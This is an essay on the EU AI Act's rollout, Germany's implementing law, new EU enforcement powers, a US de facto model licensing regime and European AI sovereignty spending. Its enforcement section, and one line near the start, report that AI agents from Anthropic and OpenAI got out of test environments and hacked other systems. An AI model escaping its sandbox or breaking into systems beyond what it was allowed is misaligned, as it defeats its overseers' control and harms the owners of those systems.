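The delay also means that the EU's stricter rules for hiring software will apply later than its rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in the summer of 2025. In their book, Meckel and Steinacker wanted nearly the reverse, with regulators starting with problems such as discrimination. After the break-ins by AI models in 2026, there is a good case for the EU's order.

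Their wish for clear liability has been only partly met. In 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. A revised directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and helps people who suffer injury or property damage. It is unlikely to help the rejected job applicant, who has suffered neither.

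In Germany, companies had to wait for the authorities as well. The government did not publish its first draft of a law to implement the AI Act until September 2025, after the deadline for naming the authorities in charge. According to *The AI Act in Germany* (2026), a paper from the Berlin research institute IEP, the government tried to balance effective market supervision, the powers of the federal states and support for innovation in the draft. These aims can conflict. For example, a single national authority is simpler for companies, but the states have supervisory powers of their own.

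Germany has since adopted the law, more than a year late. The internet industry association eco called it a good framework but said its success would depend on enforcement, which it wants to be consistent across Europe, legally certain and proportionate. The book makes much the same demand for certainty. eco also welcomed a clause that provides for a review of how well the authorities do their job.

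### Enforcement in Brussels and early access in Washington

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026).

The Act may soon face its first large test. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, Reuters reported that month, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are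 right, Europe's powerful tools do not cover one of the most serious dangers. Otherwise, the case will show that Europe can hold foreign developers to account without building comparable models itself, because those developers want access to its market.

The United States has moved away from leaving developers alone. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare calls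 the result a licensing system in practice.

This outdates the usual contrast between a regulated Europe and a free America, including any version of it in a chapter written in 2023. It also helps the authors' argument. A developer in Europe can read the AI Act and dispute a fine in court, even if the text is long and hard to apply. As of early November 2026, the American administration was refusing to release information on its AI testing framework ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework", The Information, November 2026). Companies can hardly plan around secret or improvised rules, though such rules may be quicker to adapt to a new danger.

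European politicians have responded by emphasising independence more. In *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*, Bracy (2026) observed a shift from regulation towards technological sovereignty as the Commission presented a package on chips, cloud computing and AI. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, wants to speed up without weakening the EU's digital rules, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). She also indicated that the EU is unlikely to buy shares in AI companies, an idea the Trump administration was considering.

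On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. World Summit AI's *Europe's Real AI Sovereignty Playbook* (2026) puts the public funding at €10 billion, with at least €20 billion more from private investors. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, not all of it on AI, Fortune reported in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026). The gigafactories could give European developers and researchers more computing power of their own, but Europe will still trail the American companies.

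Good rules cannot replace this kind of investment. A European company that builds its product on an American model can comply fully with the AI Act and still lose the model overnight because of a decision in Washington. It can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready or by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though for now the best open-weight models are Chinese.
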